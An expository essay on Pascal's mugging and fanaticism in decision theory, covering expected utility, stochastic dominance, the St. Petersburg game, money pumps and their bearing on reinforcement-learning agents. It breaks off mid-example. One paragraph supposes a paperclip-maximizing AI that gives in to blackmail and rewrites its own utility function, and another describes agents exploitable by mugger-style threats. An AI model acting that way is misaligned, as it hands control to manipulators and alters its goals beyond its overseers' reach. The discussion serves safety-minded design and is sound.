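# Background uncertainty, stochastic dominance and decision rules that resist fanaticism in artificial agents

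## What is fanaticism, and why does it matter for an artificial agent?

Pascal's mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what will result. A stranger asks the agent for five dollars and promises in return to save 10³⁰ lives, by means the agent cannot check. The agent finds the story absurd but not impossible, and puts the chance that paying would save those lives at 10⁻²⁰.

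The textbook method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products, and choose the option with the largest total. For paying the stranger, the total is 10⁻²⁰ × 10³⁰ = 10¹⁰, or ten billion lives. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) cites an estimate that the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets, prevents the death of one young child for every $3,710 it receives. At that rate, donating the five dollars would save roughly 0.00135 of a life, so the total for paying the stranger is about seven trillion times larger. An agent that uses this method can refuse only if it puts the probability below about 1.35 × 10⁻³³, and the stranger can respond by promising to save more lives.

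Few people think the agent should pay. Fanaticism is the thesis that, however small the probability, some number would be large enough to make paying the right choice. Philosophers have proposed several rules that let an agent refuse, but each has odd consequences of its own. An artificial agent that chooses by the arithmetic above will hand over the money, so the problem is a practical one for anyone who builds such agents.

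### Two muggers

The case began as a worry about machines. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), the stranger threatens to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. In Donald Knuth's arrow notation for repeated exponentiation, 3^^3 is already 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of threes that many levels high. Yudkowsky picked such a number because it is vast but takes only a few symbols to write. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives a hypothesis a lower prior probability the longer the program needed to generate it. Adding another arrow makes the program only slightly longer, so the probability falls by only a modest factor while the number of lives at stake grows enormously. A program that strictly calculates will not dismiss the threat as a person would, unless someone designs it to.

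One reply is that paying might just as easily cause the deaths. But the two chances would have to cancel exactly, as Yudkowsky pointed out, because any leftover difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 swamps everything else. (The 10⁻²⁰ in the opening example stands for that leftover, the net difference that paying makes.)

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the case into a dialogue in which the mugger makes a promise instead of a threat. The mugger, who has forgotten his gun, offers to return double the value of what is in Pascal's wallet, then ten times, then 2,000 times. Pascal replies that the more a man promises, the less likely he is to deliver. The mugger then claims magical powers to grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal's doubt is now mostly about whether the powers exist, so a larger promise barely lowers the probability that the mugger will deliver. Pascal puts that probability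 at one in ten quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for a wallet worth one happy day, which gives an expected return of 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. Every quantity in this calculation is finite, unlike in Pascal's wager, the old argument for belief in God from an infinite reward.

The problem can also arise without a mugger. Wilkinson gives the example of a donor with $2,000 who can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative research on computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minute chance of making room for endless blissful lives in the far future. Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, cites Bostrom's estimate that a future civilization descended from ours might support the equivalent of 10⁵² human lives. On that estimate, a project with a 10⁻³⁰ chance of securing such a future is worth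 10²² lives in expectation, far more than any ordinary charity.

### Expected value, expected utility and fanaticism

A prospect is a probability distribution over the possible outcomes of an option. Paying the stranger, for example, is a prospect with two outcomes: 10³⁰ lives saved with probability 10⁻²⁰, and nothing otherwise. If a prospect yields values v₁, v₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, then

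expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

expected utility = p₁u(v₁) + p₂u(v₂) + …

Here the utility function u increases with value. If it is value itself, the two sums are equal. It can also flatten out, so that the second million lives add less utility than the first.

A utility function that grows more slowly can change the agent's choice. Let u be the square root of the number of lives saved. Paying the stranger is now worth 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹⁵ = 0.00001, while a 0.00135 chance of saving one child is worth 0.00135, so the agent keeps its money for bednets. But if the stranger raises the offer to 10³⁶ lives, paying is worth 10⁻²⁰ × 10¹⁸ = 0.01, and the agent pays. The square root grows slowly but without limit, so some offer is always large enough. The same is true of any utility function that isn't bounded, meaning that no fixed limit applies to the utility of every outcome. Wilkinson grants that expected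 utility theory can avoid fanaticism by using a bounded function, but argues that the drawbacks are too great.

Wilkinson defines fanaticism by comparing a safe bet, which yields value v for certain, with a long shot, which yields V with probability ε and nothing otherwise. Fanaticism is the claim that for every v, and every ε above zero, some finite V is large enough to make the long shot better. Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks value has no upper limit accepts this claim, because the long shot has the higher expected value whenever V is greater than v/ε.

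The matching thesis about losses is that, for any sure loss and any probability above zero, some possible loss is so large that the agent must accept the sure loss rather than run that risk of the larger one. Yudkowsky's mugger relies on this thesis, and Bostrom's relies on the one about gains. People tend to resist the thesis about losses less, perhaps because it resembles insurance.

Anti-fanaticism is the opposing thesis that sufficiently small probabilities may carry only limited weight, whatever the stakes. Tarsney takes a position between the two, objecting that expected value maximization requires agents to take long-shot gambles, which seem optional. Tarsney does not think taking them is irrational.

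### Stochastic dominance

Some choices can be made without weighing probabilities against stakes. One prospect stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value, and a higher chance for at least one level. (This is first-order dominance; weaker kinds exist.) The table shows four ways of saving lives.

| Prospect | Chance of saving at least 10 | At least 100 | At least 10,000 | Expected lives |
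|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 50% chance of 10, 30% chance of 100 | 80% | 30% | 0% | 35 |
| B: 50% chance of 10, 20% chance of 100 | 70% | 20% | 0% | 25 |
| Safe bet: 10 for certain | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 |
| Long shot: 1% chance of 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 100 |

A dominates B, so for any number of lives, A gives at least as good a chance of saving at least that many. B may well still save more people if the two depend on separate draws. Every agent whose utility rises with value will rank A above B, however cautious or bold that agent is, so the principle has few opponents.

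Stochastic dominance fails to settle many choices. The safe bet has the better chance of saving at least ten people, the long shot has the better chance of saving at least a hundred, and so neither dominates. An agent guided by dominance alone could take either, even though their expected values differ by a factor of ten. Tarsney nevertheless proposes to base a general theory of choice on stochastic dominance. The proposal relies on background uncertainty, which is uncertainty about value that the present choice does not affect. With enough background uncertainty, many ordinary gambles with higher expected value than the alternatives also dominate them, while the most extreme long shots may not.

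### Axioms and money pumps

Defenders of expected utility usually argue from axioms, which are conditions that an agent's preferences between prospects ought to meet. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends a standard set of four, three of which matter a great deal for fanaticism.

Transitivity is the most familiar: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them, which rules out gaps in its preferences. A gap differs from indifference because a small bonus doesn't close it. Someone who cannot rank a career in medicine against a career in music probably still couldn't if the doctor's salary rose by ten dollars, whereas someone who was indifferent would then prefer medicine.

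If an agent prefers A to B, independence requires it to keep that preference after the same chance of a third prospect is mixed into each. In Gustafsson's example, a person prefers a sure $1 million to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. This violates independence because the second pair is the first pair with a one-in-three chance of nothing mixed into each option.

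The fourth axiom is continuity, roughly the condition that a tiny enough chance of something worse cannot overturn a preference. An agent that satisfies all four axioms chooses as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function, at least among prospects with finitely many outcomes. The axioms don't determine which function, and it may be bounded, so an agent can satisfy them all without being a fanatic.

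Why should an agent care about axioms? A common answer is that violating them leaves it open to a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable by the agent's own preferences, that leaves it with something worse than it could have had. In Gustafsson's story a new professor has contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500 and contract C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The professor prefers A to B and B to C, because a small rise in pay doesn't make up for the lower rank, but prefers C to A, because a large one does. The dean, for $20 a time, makes three swaps:

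1. The professor gives up A for C.
2. The professor gives up C for B.
3. The professor gives up B for A.

The professor now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer.

A professor who foresaw these swaps could reason backwards, see that the second leads to the third, and stop at C. Gustafsson therefore rearranges the offers so that foresight leads to the loss. The dean first offers to let the professor keep A for good in return for a fee. If the professor refuses, the dean offers B, and if the professor refuses that, the dean offers C. At the last stage the professor would take C over A, so the middle stage is in effect a choice between B and C, and the professor would take B. The first stage is therefore a choice between B and A minus the fee. The professor prefers A to B by more than the fee and so pays, even though refusing all three offers would have kept A for free.

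Rules that refuse long shots can produce circular preferences like the professor's, which expose an agent to money pumps. Fanatical preferences are also open to money pumps, though of a different kind.

### The St. Petersburg game

Trouble with small chances of large prizes is much older than either mugger. The history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* starts with a letter that the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1713. In the modern form of the game, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on flip n, the player wins 2ⁿ dollars. The chance of stopping at flip n is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is

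½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

and the sum exceeds every finite number. A player who maximizes expected money should pay any finite price for one game, although half of all games pay $2 and three quarters pay no more than $4.

The game's infinite expected value depends on extremely unlikely payouts. If the bank can pay at most 2⁴⁰ dollars, a little over a trillion, the expected value is exactly $41. Without the cap, the rest comes from payouts above that amount, whose combined probability is less than one in a trillion.

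Gabriel Cramér suggested in 1728 that people value money by the use they can make of it. He calculated that a player who values money by its square root should pay only about 2.9 coins to play his version of the game, which starts from a prize of one coin. Daniel Bernoulli made a similar proposal ten years later, using a logarithm. Both proposals work when the prizes double, but fail if the prizes grow fast enough. With prizes of 4ⁿ dollars, for example, a player with square-root utility has an expected utility of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that for any unbounded utility function, some schedule of prizes restores the paradox.

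The game also causes trouble for agents that never play it. As Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson observed, any probability above zero of being offered the game, multiplied by its infinite expectation, is still infinite. If two options each carry a slight chance of leading to the game, both have infinite expected value, and the agent can't choose between them by comparing expectations. The mugging is milder in this respect because its sums are finite, so the agent can still compare expected values.

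### How a learning agent inherits the problem

In reinforcement learning, a program acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward at each step. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the total reward along one run, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward h steps ahead is multiplied by γʰ. The return varies by chance from run to run, and its probability distribution under a policy is called the return distribution. *An Analysis of Categorical Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the control task as finding the policy with the highest expected return.

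Maximizing expected return uses the same arithmetic as the mugging, with the return distribution as the prospect and the expected return as its expected value. Suppose one action gives a certain return of 10, and another gives 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. Their expected returns are equal, but the second is much riskier. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that two actions can have the same average return and very different risk profiles. If the prize rises to 1,001, an agent that maximizes expected return must take the gamble. The same is true at a probability of 10⁻²⁰ if the prize is large enough.

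One condition for fanaticism to do damage is that rewards have no upper limit. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, no return exceeds 100, so a 10⁻²⁰ chance can add at most 10⁻¹⁸ to the expected return. Discounting without a limit on rewards is not enough. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) notes that an artificial agent offered the St. Petersburg game will still play if expected rewards grow faster than the discount shrinks them. With one flip per step and γ at 0.99, the ordinary game has an expected value of 99. If the prize grows by a factor of 2.1 per flip instead of 2, the expected value is infinite despite the discount.

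The other condition is that the agent's model of the world gives some probability to remote hypotheses. A program that learns only by averaging past returns will almost certainly never meet a one-in-10²⁰ event, even in a trillion runs, so its estimates will leave such events out. This omission results from limited experience, but it protects the program from muggers. A planner that assigns probabilities to things it has never observed lacks this protection. Yudkowsky's imagined machine is such a planner, and so is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives some weight to every computable environment. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) showed that for agents with beliefs this broad, an unbounded utility function may leave no well-defined expectation to maximize.

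Researchers have used the loss side of the mugging as a safety device. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, study a Bayesian learner whose true rewards all lie between 0 and 1, but which also treats a large negative reward, −L, as possible. Once it has seen consistently high rewards, the learner avoids novel schemes that might plausibly lead to −L, even though no such reward exists in its environment.

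*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. A blackmailer tells it to give up some resources or see paperclips eradicated on a cosmic scale, and a credence of 10⁻¹² in the threat is enough to make it comply. The paper suggests that the machine might rewrite its own utility function to become immune to such threats. This makes sense if blackmailers are less likely to threaten a machine they know is immune. If the threats would come anyway, the machine has no reason to make the change, because immunity is a loss by its current utility function.

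It remains unclear how closely real AI systems resemble expected utility maximizers. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats the expected utility maximizer as one of two views of an AI agent, the other being an active predictor, and precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs are still missing. The problem of fanaticism does not depend on which goals the agent has. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes, so an agent that values paperclips is as exposed to fanaticism as one that values lives.

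### Where a remedy can act

A designer who wants the agent to turn the stranger down can change the decision rule, the utility function or the probabilities.

Changing the decision rule means the agent no longer ranks options by their probability-weighted sums. It might choose by stochastic dominance, or discount small probabilities and treat a chance of 10⁻²⁰ as zero. In a learning system, this changes the criterion the planner uses to compare return distributions.

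A designer can also keep the probability-weighted sum of utilities but bound the utility function. The stranger's offer then adds at most 10⁻²⁰ times the distance to the upper limit, whatever number the stranger names. In practice, the designer caps rewards or transforms the return. Utility need not be tied to reward at all. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI from expected return to any continuous utility function.

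The last option is to leave both of these alone and adjust the agent's prior over models of the world. A leverage penalty lowers the prior probability of a hypothesis in proportion to how much the agent could affect if the hypothesis were true. If the agent's probability of 10⁻²⁰ took no account of the size of the promise, dividing it by 10³⁰ gives 10⁻⁵⁰, and the expected value of paying is 10⁻²⁰ lives. The penalty grows with the promise, so promising more lives doesn't raise this expected value. That holds as long as utility rises no faster than the number of lives. If utility rises with the square of the number, expected utility grows with the promise despite the penalty, and the stranger can again name a number large enough to make the agent pay.

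## What are the strongest arguments for and against fanaticism?

Each of these remedies has drawbacks, which are worth accepting only if fanaticism is a mistake. Fanaticism follows from premises that most people accept, none of which assumes that the agent maximizes expected value, even though most people also think fanaticism is obviously mistaken. Paying the mugger seems ridiculous, but the most serious objections concern games with no largest prize, in which a fanatic's own preferences lead it to settle for less than it could have had.

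### The spectrum argument

Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* takes a story from Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The devil visits someone who has one year left to live and offers to replace it with a gamble that gives ten happy years with probability 0.999 and immediate death otherwise. The person accepts. The devil keeps coming back, each time multiplying the years by ten and the chance of getting them by 0.999.

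| Trades accepted | Happy years on offer | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Ten trades give the person a 99% chance of living for ten billion years, which is hard to regret. The chance drops below one half at the 693rd trade, and below the mugger's 10⁻²⁰ at the 46,029th. A person who starts with a guaranteed year of life and makes 50,000 trades will almost certainly die at once.

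The spectrum argument turns this story into a proof of fanaticism using two premises. The first is transitivity. The second, which Kosonen calls Anti-Timidity, is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight decrease in the probability of winning it. The decrease must be a fixed proportion, such as a tenth of one percent, so that enough trades bring the probability below any positive number. If the decreases could keep shrinking, the probability might never get very low. Each trade is an improvement, so by transitivity the long shot at the end is better than the safe bet at the start.

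An agent then has three options. It can be reckless and accept the whole chain, which makes it a fanatic. It can be timid and at some point refuse a slightly lower probability of winning, however large the prize. Or it can be intransitive, accepting every trade but ranking the original year above the final gamble. The intransitive agent is in the same position as the professor who paid the dean $60 for nothing, so most of the debate is about recklessness and timidity.

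Bottomley and Williamson (2024), in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, reject Anti-Timidity. Bounded utility shows what rejecting it can involve. Suppose that utility can't exceed 1, death has a utility of 0, and ten billion happy years have a utility of 0.9995. A chance p of those years is then worth 0.9995p. The devil offers the agent a slightly lower chance, 0.999p, of a much longer happy life. However many years he promises, the offer is worth at most 0.999p, so the agent refuses. Opponents of fanaticism want it to refuse when p is tiny, but it also refuses when p is 1. In that case it turns down a 99.9% chance of something far better, which has little to do with distrusting remote possibilities.

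Beckstead and Thomas find other problems with timidity. It tends to require extreme risk aversion, it can make events in remote regions of space and time relevant to choices that cannot affect them, and it still recommends some long shots. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, describes a strange long shot that bounded utility can favor. An agent is almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ happy lives, but allows a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that it contains only the agent. One option adds 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is big, and the other adds one life if the world is small. If 10¹⁰ lives are close enough to the upper limit of utility, the agent picks the tiny chance of adding one life over the near certainty of adding 10⁶⁰, because extra lives in the big world add almost no utility.

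Barrett also rejects fanaticism, but would rather ignore small probabilities than bound utility. On this view, a bigger prize can make up for a slightly lower probability as long as the lower probability is not negligible. This stops being true at the point in the devil's chain of trades where the chance becomes negligible. Barrett holds that this point is vague, like the boundary between a heap of sand and a few grains. Removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, but it would be a mistake to infer that one grain is a heap. Likewise, no single trade seems to make the chance negligible, although 50,000 trades together clearly do.

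Vagueness explains why nobody can name the trade at which to stop, but it doesn't settle what the agent should do. The devil offers the trades one at a time, and an agent that avoids the long shot has to refuse one of them. It then gives up an unlimited prize to avoid a 0.1% cut in a probability that was already close to negligible. Anyone who programs such a rule also has to choose a number for the cutoff. Still, this is less embarrassing than the consequences of bounded utility, because this odd refusal occurs only where the probabilities are already remote.

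Some readers will find the conclusion absurd and infer that one of the premises must be false. Wilkinson warns against relying on this reaction, because people handle small probabilities badly. Jurors in one study were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false positive as on evidence with a one-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. Barrett accepts that such biases exist, but thinks the case against fanaticism gets stronger on reflection. The studies do show people ignoring small chances that matter, which weakens the intuition about the mugger but doesn't show that it's wrong.

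The devil's offers also concern one person's lifespan, so someone could refuse them and still be a fanatic about morality. *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a forum post by a defender of fanaticism, takes roughly this view. It treats bounded utility as at least a little plausible for a person's own interests, but not at all plausible for moral choices.

### The argument from Anteriority

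In later work, Tarsney sets out an argument designed for moral choices, though Tarsney ends up rejecting it. It does not rely on intuitions about how much risk is worth taking. Besides transitivity, it has three premises:

- Anteriority: if two prospects give every possible person the same probability of each kind of life, including the same probability of never existing, the agent must be indifferent between them.
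- Positive Additions: for any two outcomes, adding enough people with good enough lives to one of them makes it better than the other.
- Superdominance: if every possible outcome of one prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, the agent must prefer it.

Anteriority rests on the idea that morality is about individuals. If a change leaves every individual's chances exactly as they were, nobody has a reason to welcome it or object to it.

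Suppose the safe bet creates 1,000 happy lives for certain, while a lottery has a million equally likely tickets, each of which would create a different group of 1,001 equally happy people. Whichever ticket comes up, the lottery creates 1,001 happy lives, so by Superdominance it is better than the safe bet. Now suppose instead that ticket 1 would create all million groups and the other tickets would create no one.

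| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | … | Ticket 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lottery | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | … | Group 1,000,000 |
| Rearranged lottery | All groups | Nobody | Nobody | … | Nobody |

Rearranging the lottery leaves each possible person's chance of a happy life at one in a million. By Anteriority the two lotteries are equally good, and by transitivity the rearranged one is better than the safe bet. But the rearranged lottery offers only a one-in-a-million chance of 1,001,000,000 happy lives, and otherwise nothing. The same construction works with 10²⁰ tickets, or any other number. Positive Additions guarantees that some group size is large enough, however good the safe bet is. A matching argument that adds miserable lives supports fanaticism about losses.

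Most theories of how to value populations satisfy Positive Additions, including some on which each extra person adds less value than the last. People who think that populations of different sizes can't be compared reject it, as do people who think that no amount of happiness could outweigh certain kinds of suffering. (Wilkinson reaches fanaticism by a different route, from the premise that events the agent cannot affect shouldn't change how it ranks its options.)

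The most questionable step is the rearrangement. The original lottery guarantees 1,001 happy people, and the rearranged one will almost certainly produce nobody. Someone who wants a good chance that the world as a whole turns out well has a reason to prefer the original, but Anteriority rules out that reason.

Tarsney defends this kind of concern with a story in which a black hole will wipe out life on Earth in fifty years, and humanity has the resources to build only one of two escape ships. Design 1 works only if the universe is enormous and almost certainly contains millions of other civilizations. Design 2 works only if the universe is small and humanity is probably alone in it. The two possibilities are equally probable, and the choice of ship makes no difference to any individual's chances. Even so, Design 2 seems preferable, because some civilization will then probably flourish whichever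 possibility is true. With Design 1, there is an even chance that the ship fails in a universe that probably contains no other intelligent life.

If it is reasonable to prefer Design 2, then Anteriority is false, and the story shows this with only finitely many possibilities. A defender of Anteriority can answer that Design 2 gives nobody a better chance of anything. Tarsney thinks it would even be reasonable to pay a small extra tax for Design 2, and the defender will ask whom that tax would benefit. They disagree about whether the overall fate of the world can matter in a way that no individual's chances reflect.

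### When the premises contradict one another

The argument also has a formal problem. If prospects can have infinitely many possible outcomes, Anteriority and Superdominance contradict each other, given that adding people can make any outcome either better or worse.

The following case is a simple version of Tarsney's proof. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the number of flips determines who exists and how their lives go. A good life counts as +1 and a bad life as −1.

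| | 1 flip (probability 1/2) | 2 flips (1/4) | 3 flips (1/8) | 4 flips (1/16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Group of 2 | Do not exist | +1 each | −1 each | −1 each |
| Group of 4 | Do not exist | Do not exist | +1 each | −1 each |
| Group of 8 | Do not exist | Do not exist | Do not exist | +1 each |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The pattern continues forever. Each new group is twice as large as the one before, so its good lives just outweigh all the bad lives in the earlier groups, and the total is always +1. If every good life were bad and every bad life good, the total would be −1 however many flips there are, so by Superdominance the original prospect is better.

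But the swap changes nobody's chances. Before the swap, for example, a member of the group of 2 has a 1/4 chance of a good life (exactly two flips), a 1/4 chance of a bad life (three or more) and a 1/2 chance of never existing. These probabilities are the same after the swap. The two prospects are therefore equally good by Anteriority, so no agent can satisfy both principles.

Arguments from the irrelevance of distant events face the same problem. Kosonen describes a case from the philosopher Jeffrey Russell that compares a St. Petersburg game that yields 2ⁿ happy lives with a slightly worse one that yields 2ⁿ − 1, which the first dominates. If events on a distant planet are irrelevant to choices here, then two copies of the better game, one on each planet, should be better than two copies of the worse game.

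Now suppose a single dime determines n for every copy, and in the worse game a penny decides which planet gets 2 × 2ⁿ − 1 lives and which gets one. Each planet, taken alone, faces exactly the same probabilities as in the worse game. Yet the two prizes always add up to 2 × 2ⁿ lives, the same total that two copies of the better game would give.

A fanatic can respond by restricting one of the principles to prospects with finitely many outcomes. The arguments for fanaticism use only such prospects, so they still work. Tarsney objects that the reasoning behind Anteriority applies equally to a million tickets and to infinitely many. If it fails for infinitely many, it's hard to see why anyone should trust it for a million. Barrett raises the same objection to restricted versions of the principle that distant events are irrelevant.

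Kosonen leaves open whether we can learn anything about finite cases from infinite ones. There is some reason to doubt it, since many sound rules for finite sums fail for infinite ones. For example, rearranging the terms of an infinite series can change its total, but this doesn't show that order matters in finite sums. The contradiction removes some of the support for Anteriority, but the spacecraft story is the more direct objection to it.

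### A money pump for fanatics

Infinite games are also a problem for fanaticism. An agent that maximizes expected lives must prefer a St. Petersburg game to every prize the game could yield. Other fanatics will have the same problem with some version of the game, because for any prize, fanaticism guarantees another so good that even a small chance of it beats having the first for certain. Someone can combine a series of such prizes into a game that the agent prefers to each of its possible results.

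This makes the agent vulnerable to a money pump. In one example, three games have happy lives as prizes. A blue coin determines the result of both Blue and Blue Plus, and a separate green coin determines the result of Green.

| Flips until heads | 1 | 2 | 3 | n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/2ⁿ |
| Green | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2ⁿ |
| Blue | 4 | 8 | 16 | 2 × 2ⁿ |
| Blue Plus | 8 | 16 | 32 | 4 × 2ⁿ |

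At node 0, the agent chooses between Blue and Blue Plus. If it takes Blue, it has no more choices to make. If it takes Blue Plus, it first sees how the blue coin falls and can then exchange its prize for a chance to play Green.

At node 1, the blue coin has landed heads on the first flip, and the agent holds a prize of 8 lives. It swaps this prize for Green because it prefers Green to any finite number of lives. For the same reason, it gives up 16 lives at node 2, where the coin has taken two flips, 32 lives at node 3, and the prize at every later node.

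At node 0, the agent can foresee that taking Blue Plus will leave it with Green, so its real choice is between Blue and Green. Blue dominates Green, so the agent takes Blue. Yet it could have taken Blue Plus and kept the prize, which would have given it exactly twice as much as Blue however the coin fell.

Kosonen describes a version in which the agent loses money. The agent holds a game that pays 2ⁿ + 1 and knows that, once it sees the result, it will pay $100 to exchange that result for a new game that pays 2ⁿ. It therefore pays $50 in advance to prevent the exchange, although it could have kept the original game for free by declining every offer.

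A fanatical agent could avoid this problem through resolute choice, which means adopting the best plan at the start and sticking to it. Here it would take Blue Plus and refuse to swap, whatever prize it won. But when the agent reaches node 1 with 8 lives, it prefers Green, without having forgotten anything or made a mistake. It is unclear why its earlier plan should override its current preference. A designer could build the commitment into a machine, but the machine would then sometimes act against its own ranking of prospects.

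Tarsney thinks the fanatic's better reply is to deny that following a dominated plan is always irrational. Each swap is right by the agent's own preferences, and only the whole infinite set of swaps produces a loss. On this reply, the agent is unlucky to be in a situation where it can't coordinate its choices, but its preferences are not at fault.

The pump also depends on Green having no largest prize. With prizes capped at 2⁴⁰, as in the bank example, Green would be worth only 41 lives, so an agent that won 64 from Blue Plus would keep them.

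Agents that ignore small probabilities are open to money pumps too. Barrett argues that the pumps against fanatics are worse, because a fanatic holding a St. Petersburg game can end up paying a finite fee of any size to get back the game it started with. But this comparison doesn't account for how easily the pumps arise. Barrett's example of a pump against ignoring small probabilities needs only two boxes with a few dollar prizes, whereas the pump against fanatics needs a game with infinitely many possible prizes.

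Even if fanatical preferences are irrational, anti-fanaticism doesn't follow unless preferences must be complete. An agent might instead have a preference gap between the safe bet and the long shot, neither preferring one nor being indifferent. Tarsney doubts that rationality requires complete preferences, and concludes that an agent may either limit the weight it gives to small probabilities or leave such gaps.

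### Must a fanatic pay the mugger?

Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, denies the debate's usual assumption that a fanatic has to pay the mugger, using two cases. In one, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to save a quadrillion people in another dimension with a magic spell. In the other, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children, and promises to release it in return for pocket change if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days. Kaczmarek would refuse the man and pay the warlord, even if the two offers had the same expected value. A rule that ignores small probabilities can't explain the difference if the two chances are equally small.

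Kaczmarek argues that snow in Los Angeles, though very unlikely, fits our best understanding of how the world works, while interdimensional magic does not. Kaczmarek proposes that a rational agent may ignore outlandish outcomes. An outcome is outlandish if it could occur only under models of the world that the agent barely believes, and the agent's combined credence in all such models must be tiny.

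That last condition handles disagreements in physics. Suppose someone has built a device that will destroy the world if string theory is correct and do nothing if its rival, loop quantum gravity, is correct. The disaster is outlandish by the standards of loop quantum gravity, but a person who thinks the two theories equally likely obviously shouldn't switch the device on.

The proposal blocks the mugger's usual tactic of promising ever larger rewards, because the agent may disregard a promise so large that only magic or something like it could fulfil it. Kaczmarek doesn't claim that this stops every swindler, since the warlord might be lying too.

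One worry is that the proposal still neglects small probabilities, now by ignoring improbable models. The proposal also conflicts with stochastic dominance. Suppose the man with the spell offers a slightly better chance of saving slightly more people than the warlord does, for the same price. His offer dominates the warlord's, but an agent that ignores magic will pay the warlord. A fanatic who refuses the mugger on these grounds must therefore hold that a probability's source can matter as well as its size.

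### Tests for a non-fanatical rule

The least a non-fanatical rule should do is refuse the mugger whatever he promises. Square-root utility, for example, fails this test.

A rule that resists fanaticism can also reject gambles worth taking. Barrett describes a donor who can either save 1,000 lives for certain or fund research with a 90% chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. A good rule should lead the donor to fund the research, but an agent with bounded utility may decline if it thinks the world already contains so much value that further lives hardly count. The warlord's offer poses the same problem at much lower probabilities, where rules that ignore small chances have more difficulty.

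A decision rule should respect stochastic dominance even among options it treats as negligible. An agent choosing between a 10⁻²⁰ chance of saving a hundred people and a 10⁻²¹ chance of saving ninety should take the first. If the rule rounds both chances down to zero, it needs some way to break the tie. The rule should also keep the agent from following a plan that is certain to turn out worse than another available plan, at least when the prizes are finite.

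The hardest test for rules that resist fanaticism concerns small changes in probability. For example, a candidate might already have an even chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. If a sure gain should outweigh a 10⁻²⁰ chance of an enormous prize, it seems that it should also outweigh an increase of 10⁻²⁰ in a chance that is already large. Bounded utility and most ways of ignoring small probabilities don't guarantee this. Any rule that does guarantee it gives the agent circular preferences, provided that for every outcome there is a better one and the agent always prefers a better outcome to a worse one.

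## How does background uncertainty make the better bet stochastically dominant?

Tarsney proposes stochastic dominance as the only rule, so an agent may choose any option that no available alternative dominates. At first sight this seems far too permissive, because an agent could choose a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving 1,000.

Tarsney answers that an agent who cares about the total value in the world never faces such a choice in isolation, because it always has background uncertainty.

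### Foreground and background

Suppose a young worker is choosing a fund for her retirement account and cares only about her total wealth when she retires. Her choice affects only the part of that wealth that comes from the fund. The rest is the background, which she will have whichever fund she picks, though she doesn't know how large it will be.

Tarsney's model applies this to choices in general. The total value of an outcome is the foreground value, which the choice produces, plus the background value. The background value must be independent of which option the agent picks and of how that option turns out. For an agent who cares about the world as a whole, the background includes past lives, distant planets and whatever else it cannot affect.

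Let β(x) be the probability density of the background at value x. If an option has foreground values v₁, v₂, … with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, the density of its total value is

p₁β(x − v₁) + p₂β(x − v₂) + …

Here β(x − v₁) is the background curve shifted v₁ units to the right. An option's overall prospect is therefore a weighted sum of shifted copies of that curve, and the agent checks for dominance between these prospects.

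### Two lives to gain, one to lose

Tarsney's main example compares doing nothing with a gamble that is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. The gamble has an expected value of half a life saved. Without background uncertainty, neither option stochastically dominates the other, because the gamble is more likely to save two lives but doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death.

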